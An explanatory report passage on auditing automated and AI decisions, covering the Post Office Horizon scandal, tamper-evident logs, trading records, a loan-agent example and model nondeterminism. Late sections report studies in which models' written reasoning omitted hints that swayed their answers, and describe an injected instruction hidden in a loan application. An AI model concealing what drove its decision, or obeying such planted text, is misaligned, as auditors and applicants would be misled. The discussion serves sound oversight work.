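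Fujitsu did not log the activity of its most powerful users before 2009. From then until July 2015 it logged only when they logged on and off, so the log could show that someone had access to the accounts on a certain day but not what they did. The subpostmasters' expert counted 2,175 uses of one such role between 2009 and 2019. The whole support centre held that role for years, contrary to Fujitsu's internal documents. Fraser found that Fujitsu had tried to keep the extent of these powers from the court and might not have told even the Post Office everything.

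He concluded that until 2017 there was a material risk that Horizon itself had caused a branch's shortfall. He found the first version, in use until 2010, "not remotely robust", the next only slightly better, and the one introduced in 2017 much more reliable. He did not decide what had caused any particular person's shortfall, or whether any conviction was wrong. Courts later began to overturn convictions, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash the rest.

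### The presumption that a computer works properly

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, which put subpostmasters who blamed the computer at a disadvantage. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer's document to show that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69. The Post Office also argued for the change, and it began its Horizon prosecutions in the year the repeal took effect.

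The barrister Paul Marshall, cited in Solicitors Journal, calls the repeal a "colossal" error. He argues that it rested on the false beliefs that operators can usually see computer errors and that operators cause most of them. Fraser found that some Horizon bugs went unnoticed for years and that the system did not alert subpostmasters to them, which supports Marshall on the first point. A defendant could in theory have rebutted the presumption with evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office had that evidence.

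The government began to reconsider the presumption in January 2025. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) blames the Horizon convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. The ministry correctly warns that a new rule would not stop a party from misleading a court. But a rule that made the Post Office prove Horizon's reliability would have given defence lawyers specific claims to challenge at each trial. The ministry also worries that requiring prosecutors to prove that every device worked would cause delay. It suggests that the law might distinguish text messages and social media posts from evidence that software itself generates. This distinction seems sensible, because Horizon had calculated the disputed shortfalls.

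Neither the old rule nor the new one suits AI very well. The academic project PROBabLE Futures told the ministry in April 2025 that both are outdated because police and courts now use systems whose outputs are only probabilities. A credit model can work as its developers intended and still rate as risky many people who would have repaid, so a court would learn little from proof that the computer worked properly unless it also had the model's error rates.

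The call for evidence, *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), closed on 15 April 2025. In September 2026 the Ministry of Justice page was still labelled "Closed call for evidence", with no sign of a decision.

The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* describes plans, announced in July 2026, to let police use AI to review and summarise digital material when looking for evidence that prosecutors must disclose. An average fraud case contains more than 4 million documents, so officers need help. But if the software overlooks an engineer's email about a bug, the defence may never learn about it. A record of what the software searched for and set aside would at least let someone check for such omissions.

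In the United States, the federal courts' rule-makers have proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707. Under the existing Rule 702, a party that calls an expert must show that the testimony rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Rule 707 would apply the same test to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if the test would apply to a human witness giving that evidence. It would exempt simple scientific instruments. Public comment on the draft ran from August 2025 to 16 February 2026. The rule would need the Supreme Court's approval, and on the usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027. It might not cover a system like Horizon, because American courts often admit routine accounts as business records without any expert.

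### How a hash chain exposes a change

The rules of evidence determine who has to prove that a record is reliable. A *tamper-evident log* gives that party evidence, because it lets people detect later changes to its entries, though it does not prevent those changes.

Most designs use a *hash function*, a calculation that turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. A common one, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing a single digit gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same fingerprint.

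In a *hash chain*, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry's own record and the previous fingerprint:

*h(i) = H(h(i − 1), record i)*

Here *H* is the hash function and *h(i)* is the fingerprint of entry *i*. The first entry uses an agreed starting value. Suppose a branch log has three entries, and someone later changes the amount in the second from £76.09 to £706.09. The fingerprints below are invented and shortened to four characters.

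| Entry | Original record | Stored fingerprint | Fingerprint recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stamps sold, £12.00 | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| 2 | Bill paid, £76.09 | b71c | 09e4 |
| 3 | Cash withdrawn, £80.00 | 5d20 | c8f7 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain finds that entry 2 no longer matches its stored fingerprint. If the person who changed the entry also replaces b71c with 09e4, entry 2 passes, but entry 3 fails because its fingerprint depended on b71c. That person has to replace entry 3's fingerprint as well, and every later one in a longer log. The whole chain is then consistent again, and only someone who wrote down 5d20 before the change can tell that the log used to be different.

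### Proving one record among a million

To check a record against the last fingerprint in a chain, an auditor needs every entry after that record. A *Merkle tree* makes this check much quicker. The software calculates a fingerprint for each record, then a new fingerprint from each pair of fingerprints, and repeats the pairing until only one, the *root*, is left.

With four records, it hashes 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, then hashes the two results together to get the root. To prove that record 3 is in the tree, the operator supplies the fingerprint of record 4 and the combined fingerprint of records 1 and 2. The auditor calculates the fingerprint of record 3 herself, combines it with the two she received, and checks that the result equals the root.

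Each doubling of the number of records adds one fingerprint to the proof, so a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records needs only 20 fingerprints. At 32 bytes each, they total 640 bytes.

A refused applicant could use such a proof to check that the lender's log contains the record of her decision, without seeing anyone else's file. The lender would have to add a random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who received a neighbouring fingerprint could hash likely records, such as "refused, 9.1 percent", until one matched.

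### What a valid log doesn't prove

| What may have gone wrong | How the log could still pass every check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An entry was false from the start | The software read an income of 3,100 as 310 and logged 310 | None in the log itself; compare the entry with the payslip |
| A decision never reached the log | The system crashed after refusing the applicant but before writing the entry | Store a receipt before the decision takes effect; compare the log with letters or payments |
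| Someone cut off the end | The operator deleted the last 10 of 100 entries, and the other 90 form a valid chain | An outside witness who holds the latest fingerprint and the number of entries |
| The operator rebuilt the chain | He changed entry 2 and recalculated everything after it | The same kind of witness |

Sequence numbers expose only some missing entries. If a log skips from 56 to 58, anyone can see that entry 57 is missing. But the numbering shows no gap when the software never gave a decision a number, or when entries are missing from the end of the log.

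Reconciliation means comparing the log with something outside it. If a lender posted 1,000 refusal letters but its log shows 998 refusals, the log is missing at least two entries. Matching each letter to its entry is better than comparing totals, because a duplicate entry could hide a missing one.

The outside witness could be a regulator or a public timestamping service. It needs only the latest fingerprint and the number of entries, so it never sees customers' data. The lender can still rewrite any entries made since it last sent these, so if it sends them every midnight, it has until then to change that day's entries. A lender could also print the entry number and fingerprint in each refusal letter, so that thousands of applicants hold evidence that could reveal a later change.

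### Three proposals from 2026

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a small software library that records the steps of an AI-assisted decision in a hash chain. Each entry can point back to the ones it relied on, so a reviewer can start from a conclusion and find the documents, model outputs and human approval behind it. Recording an entry took 22.42 microseconds (millionths of a second), which is 93 times as long as adding it to an ordinary list but negligible compared with the time a model takes to answer. Checking 100,000 entries took 1.21 seconds.

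Nakrani also changed, reordered, deleted or inserted entries in 2,000 trials, and the software detected every case. This shows that the program works as designed, but any correct hash chain should detect such changes. The trials did not separately test removing entries from the end of the log. Negi and Beshane (2026) acknowledge in *PerceptFence*, a paper mainly about privacy in screen sharing, that their own hash-chained log cannot detect this. Nakrani acknowledges that AuditWeave assumes honest recording and can't on its own detect an operator who rebuilds the whole chain. Nakrani leaves sending fingerprints to an outside witness for future work.

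The second proposal deals with decisions that never reach the log. Many systems return their answer first and save the record in the background, so a crash between the two leaves no record of the decision. Beshane's *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes software that can instead save a numbered record to disk, sign a receipt for it, and only then release the decision. The software groups the records into signed Merkle trees, and when it restarts, it rejects a log with a gap in the numbering.

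On one laptop-class processor, the median delay was 16.0 milliseconds when the software waited for the disk and 0.14 milliseconds when it didn't. Waiting also cut the number of requests it could handle from about 27,000 a second to about 240. For a lender with 50,000 applications a year, the extra delay adds up to about 13 minutes over the whole year, which is too little to justify skipping the receipt.

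Beshane acknowledges that an earlier paper on the system reported performance that the released prototype did not reproduce, so he removed part of the design and rebuilt the rest. He says the new version can't prove that a model ran, and it misses decisions that bypass the logging software. It also can't stop the holder of the signing key from showing different logs to different people, or detect that someone has restored an older, valid copy of the log.

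The third paper, Kao's *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2026), addresses the information that the length of a log entry can leak. In an ordinary medical log, a very long entry may reveal that a patient had a scan. Kao's software reduces every event to the same number of fingerprints, usually 8 to 12, and signs them. Producing one signed record took 28.4 microseconds on a single processor core, but the test used only artificial data.

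Kao proves mathematically that nobody can realistically build two different logs that end in the same fingerprint, a property called "non-equivocation" in the paper. The proof covers less than that name suggests. An operator can still show a regulator one log and a court another, each with its own final fingerprint, and go undetected unless the regulator and the court compare them. The paper also doesn't cover how signing keys are managed, and someone who steals the key could sign false evidence. Fingerprints can't replace the records, either. If the lender deletes the applicant's file, an investigator can't tell from twelve perfect fingerprints why the lender refused her.

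None of the three papers tests its system in a real dispute. Their timings don't show which design is fastest, because they come from different machines doing different work.

### What these methods would have exposed in Horizon

| What went wrong | Remedy | Would it have exposed the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Fujitsu staff could edit or delete past transactions | Hash chain, with the latest fingerprint printed in the branch each evening | Yes, for anything already in the log by that evening |
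| They could add transactions that looked like the subpostmaster's | Signature from a key that only the branch holds | Yes, unless Fujitsu could also use the key |
| Their actions left little or no record | Store a record of each action before it takes effect | Yes, if nobody could bypass the step |
| The audit store had gaps and duplicates | Sequence numbers | Yes |
| Bugs produced false shortfalls | Reconciliation with banks and other companies | Sometimes |
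| The Post Office relied on Credence | Require the original entry, with a Merkle proof | Yes, if a court or contract insisted on it |
| Fujitsu disclosed some 5,000 records of known errors after the trial | Number these records and give a witness the total | Yes, the claimants would have known how many were missing |

A hash chain alone would not have been enough, as the second row shows. A new transaction from Fujitsu doesn't alter any old entry, so the software would add it to the end of the chain, and every check would pass.

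Bugs are an even harder problem, because a tamper-evident log cannot show whether an entry was correct when it was made. One subpostmaster, whom the Post Office had trusted to train others, testified that he moved £2,000 between two terminals and that the money vanished from Horizon. A tamper-evident log would have preserved the wrong balance, and a prosecutor could have truthfully told the jury that nobody had altered it. A hash chain would also have preserved false conclusions in the fault reports. Fujitsu blamed users for some problems even after engineers or the Post Office's own auditors had seen them happen and ruled out user error.

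The Post Office reconciled Horizon's figures with those of banks and other companies, and in many years it issued more than 100,000 corrections to branch accounts. But a mismatch doesn't show who caused it. Lottery sales ran on a separate computer system, and corrections for them came to about £22.8 million in 2007. In 2012 the Post Office began to feed the lottery data into Horizon automatically, and the total fell below £1 million. Fraser took this as evidence of a deficiency in Horizon rather than carelessness in the branches. Lottery corrections had already fallen to £4.5 million in 2011, which weakens that evidence, but the automatic feed removed a source of error for which subpostmasters could be blamed.

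Subpostmasters also needed a way to record their own version of events. AuditWeave has an entry type for a person who approves an earlier step, but none specifically for someone who disputes it. Such a type would be easy to add, and in Horizon it would have let subpostmasters record their objections on the day a shortfall appeared.

In the Lepton case, the audit store already held the correct answer, but the subpostmaster needed a forensic accountant to get anyone to check it. He could have settled the matter himself if he had been able to download his own entries for free, with a proof that they matched a root hash held outside Fujitsu and the Post Office.

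## Trading algorithms and AI agents in financial firms

The record of a few minutes' trading on a financial market may be spread across hundreds of firms, whereas Fujitsu alone held the full record of each Post Office branch. Software makes most of the trading decisions. Regulators were reconstructing such decisions long before banks had AI agents, and EU rules now require firms to identify the person or algorithm behind each trade. An AI agent that handles loans is harder to audit, because several programs may contribute to one decision and the same input can produce a different answer the next day.

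### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several percent within minutes, then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Staff of the two main market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published their explanation on 30 September. They found that a large fund manager had used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The manager had set it to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast-trading programs then bought and resold contracts among themselves, which raised the volume, so the algorithm sold even faster into a falling market.

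The algorithm followed its user's instructions. No one could have explained the crash from the fund manager's log alone, because much of the damage came from different firms' programs reacting to each other. The regulators had no combined record of orders across US markets, so they had to build one from the data of separate exchanges and firms.

The official report on the 2010 flash crash took five months and did not mention Navinder Sarao, a trader based in London. In 2015 US prosecutors charged him with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. People still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash. Because a cancelled order never becomes a trade, an investigator needs records of orders as well as trades to see what he did.

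### What EU rules require in a trade record

EU rules require investment firms to report their transactions to regulators, and require firms and trading venues to keep order records for five years. The records must contain enough information to answer three questions that matter for any automated decision.

| Question | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Who decided to buy or sell? | A code for the person or algorithm within the firm |
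| Who decided how to carry out the trade? | A second code, again for a person or an algorithm |
| When did each event happen? | A time from a synchronised clock |

If a portfolio manager decides to buy 50,000 shares and an algorithm splits the purchase into 400 small orders on three exchanges, the firm reports the manager's code for the decision and the algorithm's code for the execution. If an algorithm had also picked the shares, the firm would report an algorithm's code for both. The rule on execution, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for execution of a transaction*, covers the choice of trading venue and any conditions on the order. Under the guidelines in Better Regulation's *Investment decision within the firm Field*, a firm that trades with its own money must nearly always fill in the decision code. If a client specified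 all the details of a trade, the firm enters "NORE" in the execution field instead of a code, according to an example reproduced by Better Regulation. Under the UK version of the rules, in the FCA's *Content and format of order records*, order records also carry a code for the investment decision.

The code that identifies a trading algorithm must be unique to one set of program code or one trading strategy, and the firm must use it consistently. A regulator can therefore find every trade that a faulty algorithm made. Few lenders could find every decision that a faulty credit model made unless they had chosen to record the model's version.

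The codes are weaker evidence when a person and a program both took part, because the firm names whichever was "primarily responsible" using criteria it set in advance. An employee who glances at a program's suggestion and clicks "buy" might appear in the record as the decision-maker, much like the loan officer who approves a refusal in 12 seconds. The code also doesn't explain why the algorithm traded, so an investigator needs the program and its settings to find out.

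Investigators infer causes from the order of events, so inaccurate clocks can mislead them. Suppose firm A sells at 10:00:00.000, and firm B's program reacts by selling two milliseconds later. If B's clock is five milliseconds slow, B's sale will appear to have come first, and B will seem to have started the resulting fall in price.

New EU rules on clock synchronisation, which replace a 2017 regulation, appeared in the Official Journal on 3 November 2025 as Regulation 2025/1155, according to Mondaq's *MiFID Monitor Q4 2025*. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2025) requires firms to synchronise their clocks with Coordinated Universal Time. The permitted error depends on the type of trading, and is one second for venues where people trade by voice and one millisecond for the services that publish trade data. Venues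 and their members must also know exactly where their systems add the timestamp, and review their arrangements every year. The Commission amended the regulation again in July 2026, but the summary in A&O Shearman's *EC adopts MiFIR RTS amendments on derivatives, package orders and consolidated tape* (2026) mentions only changes to published market data, not to clocks.

The rules on naming people and algorithms have not changed. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, consulted on amendments but proposed none in its *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting and RTS 24* (2025), because it wanted to review all transaction reporting together. The result of that review, ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence* (2026), attributes duplicate reports and rising costs to separate laws. ESMA wants firms to report each transaction once, which will need new legislation and could be in place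 by the second half of 2031, according to Linklaters' *ESMA's final report proposes annual net cost savings*. A-Team Insight's *Report Once* says firms may get earlier relief from "selected low-value fields". If those fields ever included the algorithm codes, regulators would have to ask each firm which program had traded.

### One loan application, three steps

A trade record has room for one decision-maker and one executor, which suits a trading algorithm fairly well. It suits an AI agent much less. Suppose a self-employed translator who has been in business for 14 months applies for a loan, and the bank uses an agent with three parts:

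1. A *retrieval step* searches the bank's documents and returns the lending policy, which asks for 24 months of accounts. The bank has since reduced this to 12 months, but the search returns the old version.
2. A *reasoning step*, which is a language model, reads the policy and her accounts and writes "income not sufficiently established".
3. An *orchestrator*, the program that runs the other parts and combines their results, applies a fixed rule and refuses anyone whose income is not established.

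A log that allows only one decision-maker would probably list the orchestrator, because it issued the refusal. But the orchestrator only applied a rule to the language model's assessment, and the model made that assessment using a policy it was given. The translator would have got her loan if the retrieval step had found the right document, even though that step did not assess her.

An investigator can change one step at a time and run the rest again.

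| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The retrieval step returns the current policy | Approval |
| The language model accepts her signed two-year contract as proof of income | Approval |
| The orchestrator sends doubtful cases to a loan officer | The officer decides |

The refusal depended on all three steps, so the agent did not make the decision at any single point. Asking which step went wrong is more useful. Here it was the retrieval step, which whoever maintains the policy documents can fix. Someone who examined only the language model would find that it had read the policy correctly.

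The bank's letter could give "length of self-employment" as the reason for refusing her. This would probably satisfy the US duty to give specific reasons, because the agent did consider that factor. The letter would be accurate even though the refusal broke the bank's own policy.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) describes three problems: several components share the decision, the evidence is scattered among them, and responsibility becomes unclear. The paper rates four types of system on six kinds of information that a good decision record should contain. Systems with fixed rules supply five of the six almost automatically, while agents supply none. These ratings come from Solozobov's own analysis, not from measurements of real systems, and a bank that adds its own record-keeping can do much better.

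### What ordinary agent logs leave out

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes AI agents deployed in US consumer credit to carry out "know your customer" checks, in which a lender verifies who an applicant is. The agents retrieved credit bureau data, verified documents and looked up which extra checks the lender's policy required. Before the agents, staff and a rule-based system handled about 100 cases a day and typically took two to three days for each. The agents resolved about four in five cases on the same day and sent the rest to people.

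The researchers found that most agent frameworks, the ready-made software for building agents, produced logs good enough for finding technical faults, but no framework produced a record of each decision that could support the reasons in a refusal letter without extra work. The lender's first version logged the agents' calls to outside tools but didn't link them to case numbers. If each case needed five calls, a day's log would contain 500 entries that nobody could reliably sort by applicant.

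The repair was laborious because the lender had to change and retest every tool so that each call carried the case number. Its internal auditors could then start from a case number and find the documents and checks behind the outcome. The researchers conclude that companies should include the case number in every call from the start.

The agents' worst failure resembles the translator's. The compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but the agents could not use the new policy until a person approved it, a step meant as a safeguard. During the delay, the agents kept demanding the check from people who no longer needed it. Internal auditors found the problem, which the system's own monitoring had not detected. A log entry saying that the agents had used the latest approved version would have been true even while they were applying the old rule.

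The paper proposes that an agent should check its own evidence before a decision becomes final. If the record has a gap, the case goes to a person. This is a good rule, because a bank can fill a gap far more easily on the day of the decision than a year later. The researchers prove that the check works if every tool call and model call passes through the logging software, but a programmer who adds a way around that software would defeat the check. They also acknowledge that a complete record can contain a wrong decision. In their published design, the log keeps only fingerprints of what each tool received and returned, so the bank has to store the contents too.

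All this comes from one deployment, described by people who worked on it, and the lender's records are confidential. The finding about missing case numbers is still plausible, because programmers writing a log for debugging have little reason to include them.

### Six questions from an auditor

*Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) describes a small experiment with software that chooses between several ways of carrying out a request and saves a record of the choice. Chernov tested which of six questions an auditor could answer from that record alone, and which from an ordinary log.

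| Question | Decision record | Ordinary log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system allow the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did it use? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected option? | Yes | Yes |
| Was a permitted alternative available? | Yes | No |
| Can someone derive the decision again from the record? | Yes | No |

The decision record contained answers to all six questions, and the ordinary log contained answers to two. But Chernov wrote the questions and also built the software that did well on them. The ordinary log came from a tool that accepts or rejects proposed changes to computer systems, not from a bank or an AI agent. Chernov acknowledges that this tool receives one proposal at a time, so its log could not have listed alternatives.

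The winning record also had gaps. It identified the original request only by a reference number, so a seventh question, "What exactly did the user ask for?", would have had no answer. It omitted the circumstances at the time of the decision, which Chernov's own definition of a good record requires.

His idea of recording the rejected options is still useful for loans. If the translator's bank could also have offered a smaller loan or sent her file to an officer, the record should show whether the agent considered these options and why it didn't choose them. Without that record, she and the bank can't argue about whether the refusal was necessary, which may be a better question than whether it was permissible.

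### Why a language model may not repeat itself

Chernov could reproduce all ten of his test decisions because his software picks the highest-scoring option that the rules allow. A bank that replays a language model's decision may get a different answer, for four main reasons.

**Sampling.** A language model writes one *token* at a time, which is a word or part of a word. It gives every possible token a score *z*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

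*probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)*

*T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are possible, "refuse" with a score of 2.0 and "approve" with 1.8. The software picks "refuse" 55 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88 percent of the time at 0.1. At zero, it always picks the highest-scoring token, so in theory the answer never changes.

**Batching.** The model's output can change even at temperature zero. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same figures in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes customers' requests in batches, and the batch size can affect the order of the additions. If "refuse" and "approve" have almost equal scores, that tiny difference can reverse the choice, and everything the model writes afterwards may change too. The translator's result could then depend on how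 busy the server was.

**Version changes.** A supplier may update a model without changing its name, or withdraw the old version altogether.

**Changed sources.** The agent may look up a policy, a web page or a credit file that somebody has edited since the decision.

Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect of batching in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They gave a large open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. When they changed the software so that the batch no longer affected the calculation, all 1,000 answers were the same, but the model ran more slowly.

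*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) tested five models by running them repeatedly on financial tasks at a temperature of zero. Two small models gave the same output every time, while the largest was consistent in only 12.5 percent of runs. That figure rests on 16 runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 36 percent. The result does not show that large models are always less stable. Consistency also depends on the software and hardware that run the model, so a bank has to test the system it actually uses.

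Each cause calls for something different in the record.

| Cause | What the bank should store | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Temperature, other settings and any random seed (the number that starts the random choices) | The supplier may not guarantee the same result from the same seed |
| Batching | The software version and type of hardware | The bank can't recreate the other customers' requests |
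| Version changes | The exact model version, or a copy of the model if the licence allows it | The supplier may have withdrawn the version |
| Changed sources | The full text that the model received, including every tool's reply | None for this cause, if the copy is complete |

The last row is the most important and the easiest for the bank to control. The bank must keep an exact copy of what the model saw, because a link to the lending policy may lead to a newer version next year. In the deployment that Guda and colleagues describe, the model received only selected fields, with personal details removed or replaced by codes, and never the applicants' documents. Replaying the original documents would therefore test a different input.

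The investigator should feed the stored replies back to the model instead of querying the credit bureau again. A new query would show how the agent would treat the translator today but wouldn't explain last year's refusal.

Above all, the bank must keep the original output, because it may never be able to produce the same text again. Replaying the decision many times helps, but even if 20 replays all end in refusal, the agent might still approve the applicant up to about 14 percent of the time. Solozobov points out that many logs hold enough data to repeat a decision but not enough to judge whether the process behind it was appropriate.

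### The model's account of its own reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but an auditor can't rely on this text as a complete record of how the model reached its decision. The text does influence the answer, because the model uses it as input while generating the rest of its response. But much of the calculation does not appear in the text, and the text may omit factors that affected the result.

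In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, tested whether AI models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 percent. In the other cases, the models often wrote long justifications for the answer.

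METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found more favourable evidence when it repeated this kind of experiment with harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model had to work through several steps to use a hint, its written reasoning nearly always showed that it had used it. So the text seems more reliable for calculations that a model can't do without writing out the steps, such as adding up 14 months of irregular income, than for a simple influence such as an applicant's address. But investigators of discrimination most need to find simple influences. Newer models have since replaced those used in both studies, and the rates may have changed in either direction.

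For an audit, a model's written reasoning is therefore useful mainly when it reveals a problem, such as distrust of the translator because of her foreign surname, which the bank would then have to explain. Reasoning that mentions only her accounts does not rule out that the surname counted against her.

The bank can check by copying the hint experiment. It changes only the surname on the application, runs each version 100 times and compares the results. If the agent approves the application in 30 runs under her own surname and 60 under a common local one, the surname affected the decision, even if the reasoning omits it. A refusal letter based on that reasoning would then leave out one of the real reasons. The bank should also check whether it received the model's actual reasoning, because some suppliers return only a summary.

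A dishonest applicant could also interfere with the reasoning. Guda and colleagues warn that text hidden in an application may act as an instruction, for example "treat this income as verified" after an employer's name. They suggest comparing the reasons in the record with those that the lender's policy would produce. This would catch an approval that breaks the policy, but not one that the policy would allow if the false income were true.

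### What supervisors ask for

The main US guidance on models in banks no longer covers AI agents. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies say a bank's general risk management should determine the controls for these systems. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, but they may still act against illegal or unsafe practices.

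In the translator's loan, the footnote excludes the language model and the agent from the guidance. The orchestrator's fixed rule on its own would also be excluded, because the guidance does not treat simple deterministic rules as models. If the agent also requested an ordinary credit score, the model behind that score would be the only part clearly covered. The bank could validate that model thoroughly and never discover that the retrieval step was returning an old policy. The bank's duty to give the translator accurate reasons still applies to the whole process.

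The agencies had some reason to wait. Rules written for models that produce numbers would not fit an agent that searches documents and calls tools, and bad guidance can be hard to withdraw once issued. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI. They do not appear to have published that request yet, though banks are already putting agents into use.

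FINRA oversees US brokers under the supervision of the SEC. Its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, is the first to treat AI agents as a separate topic, according to Guda and colleagues. In it, FINRA suggests limits on what agents may do, says that firms remain responsible for decisions that generative AI influences, and warns that outcomes can be hard to trace when an agent works through many steps. The report offers firms advice but creates no new legal duties and doesn't prescribe a format for an agent's records.

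Canada has gone further by including AI and machine learning in its general rules on models, Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. Under the guideline, the federal regulator of banks and insurers expects institutions to keep an inventory of their models, document them and monitor them in use. In *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, Friesen (2026) reported in July that institutions had less than a year before they must be able to show how their AI makes decisions. A list of models won't be enough for an agent, whose decisions can depend on more than a model. The translator's refusal, for example, came from a combination of a model, a document and a rule. A Canadian bank would do well to list the whole agent as one entry in its inventory, with its parts beneath it.

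In a report by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include auditability and traceable identity among ten principles for managing AI agents. They say that methods for governing agents are only beginning to emerge, and that research on multi-agent systems is less mature than research in some other areas.

### Proof drills

Until there are detailed rules, a supervisor could simply ask a bank to explain one decision. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, an essay by the technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas, proposes doing this regularly. In a *proof drill*, an organisation has to produce a complete file on one recent case within a short time, perhaps 72 hours. The file has four parts, which for the translator would look like this:

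| Part of the file | In the translator's case |
|---|---|
| What happened | Her application, the model's assessment and the refusal, with times |
| The system in force | The model version, its instructions, the orchestrator's rule and who approved them |
| What the decision relied on | Her accounts and the retrieved policy, with the source of each |
| Responsibility | The person in charge, the checks made and any later changes |

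Under Bouzoukas's proposal, an organisation that failed a drill would have to fix the gap and retake the test, but the failure would not be treated as proof of wrongdoing. He reports no trial of the idea, but the cases above give some indication of how it would work.

A drill would have quickly exposed the missing case numbers in the lender's first version, because staff couldn't have found the right log entries without them. It might well have missed the outdated policy, because the file would have contained a genuine, approved policy. A reviewer would have seen the error only by asking the compliance team what the rules were on that date. A supervisor should therefore have someone judge the decision as well as check that the file is complete.

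One case is also a small sample. If a share *q* of a bank's cases can't be reconstructed, the chance that a drill with *n* random cases finds at least one of them is

*1 − (1 − q)ⁿ*

If one case in five has a gap, a drill with one case has a 20 percent chance of finding a gap, while a drill with ten has an 89 percent chance. The supervisor has to choose the cases, because a bank that chose its own could prepare a complete file in advance.

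In seventy-two hours, a firm could also write a new explanation after the fact. The supervisor can guard against this by asking for the original entries and checking them against cryptographic hashes that an outside party received on the day of the decision. A drill at one firm would not explain an event like the 2010 flash crash, because supervisors would need records of the same minutes from many firms.

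The supervisor should pick cases from the list of everyone who started an application, rather than from the list of decisions. In the deployment that Guda and colleagues studied, about one in nine applicants had a working phone number or a working email address, but not both. The lender required both for its security checks, so these people could not enter the automated process, however good their credit was, and would not appear on the list of decisions.
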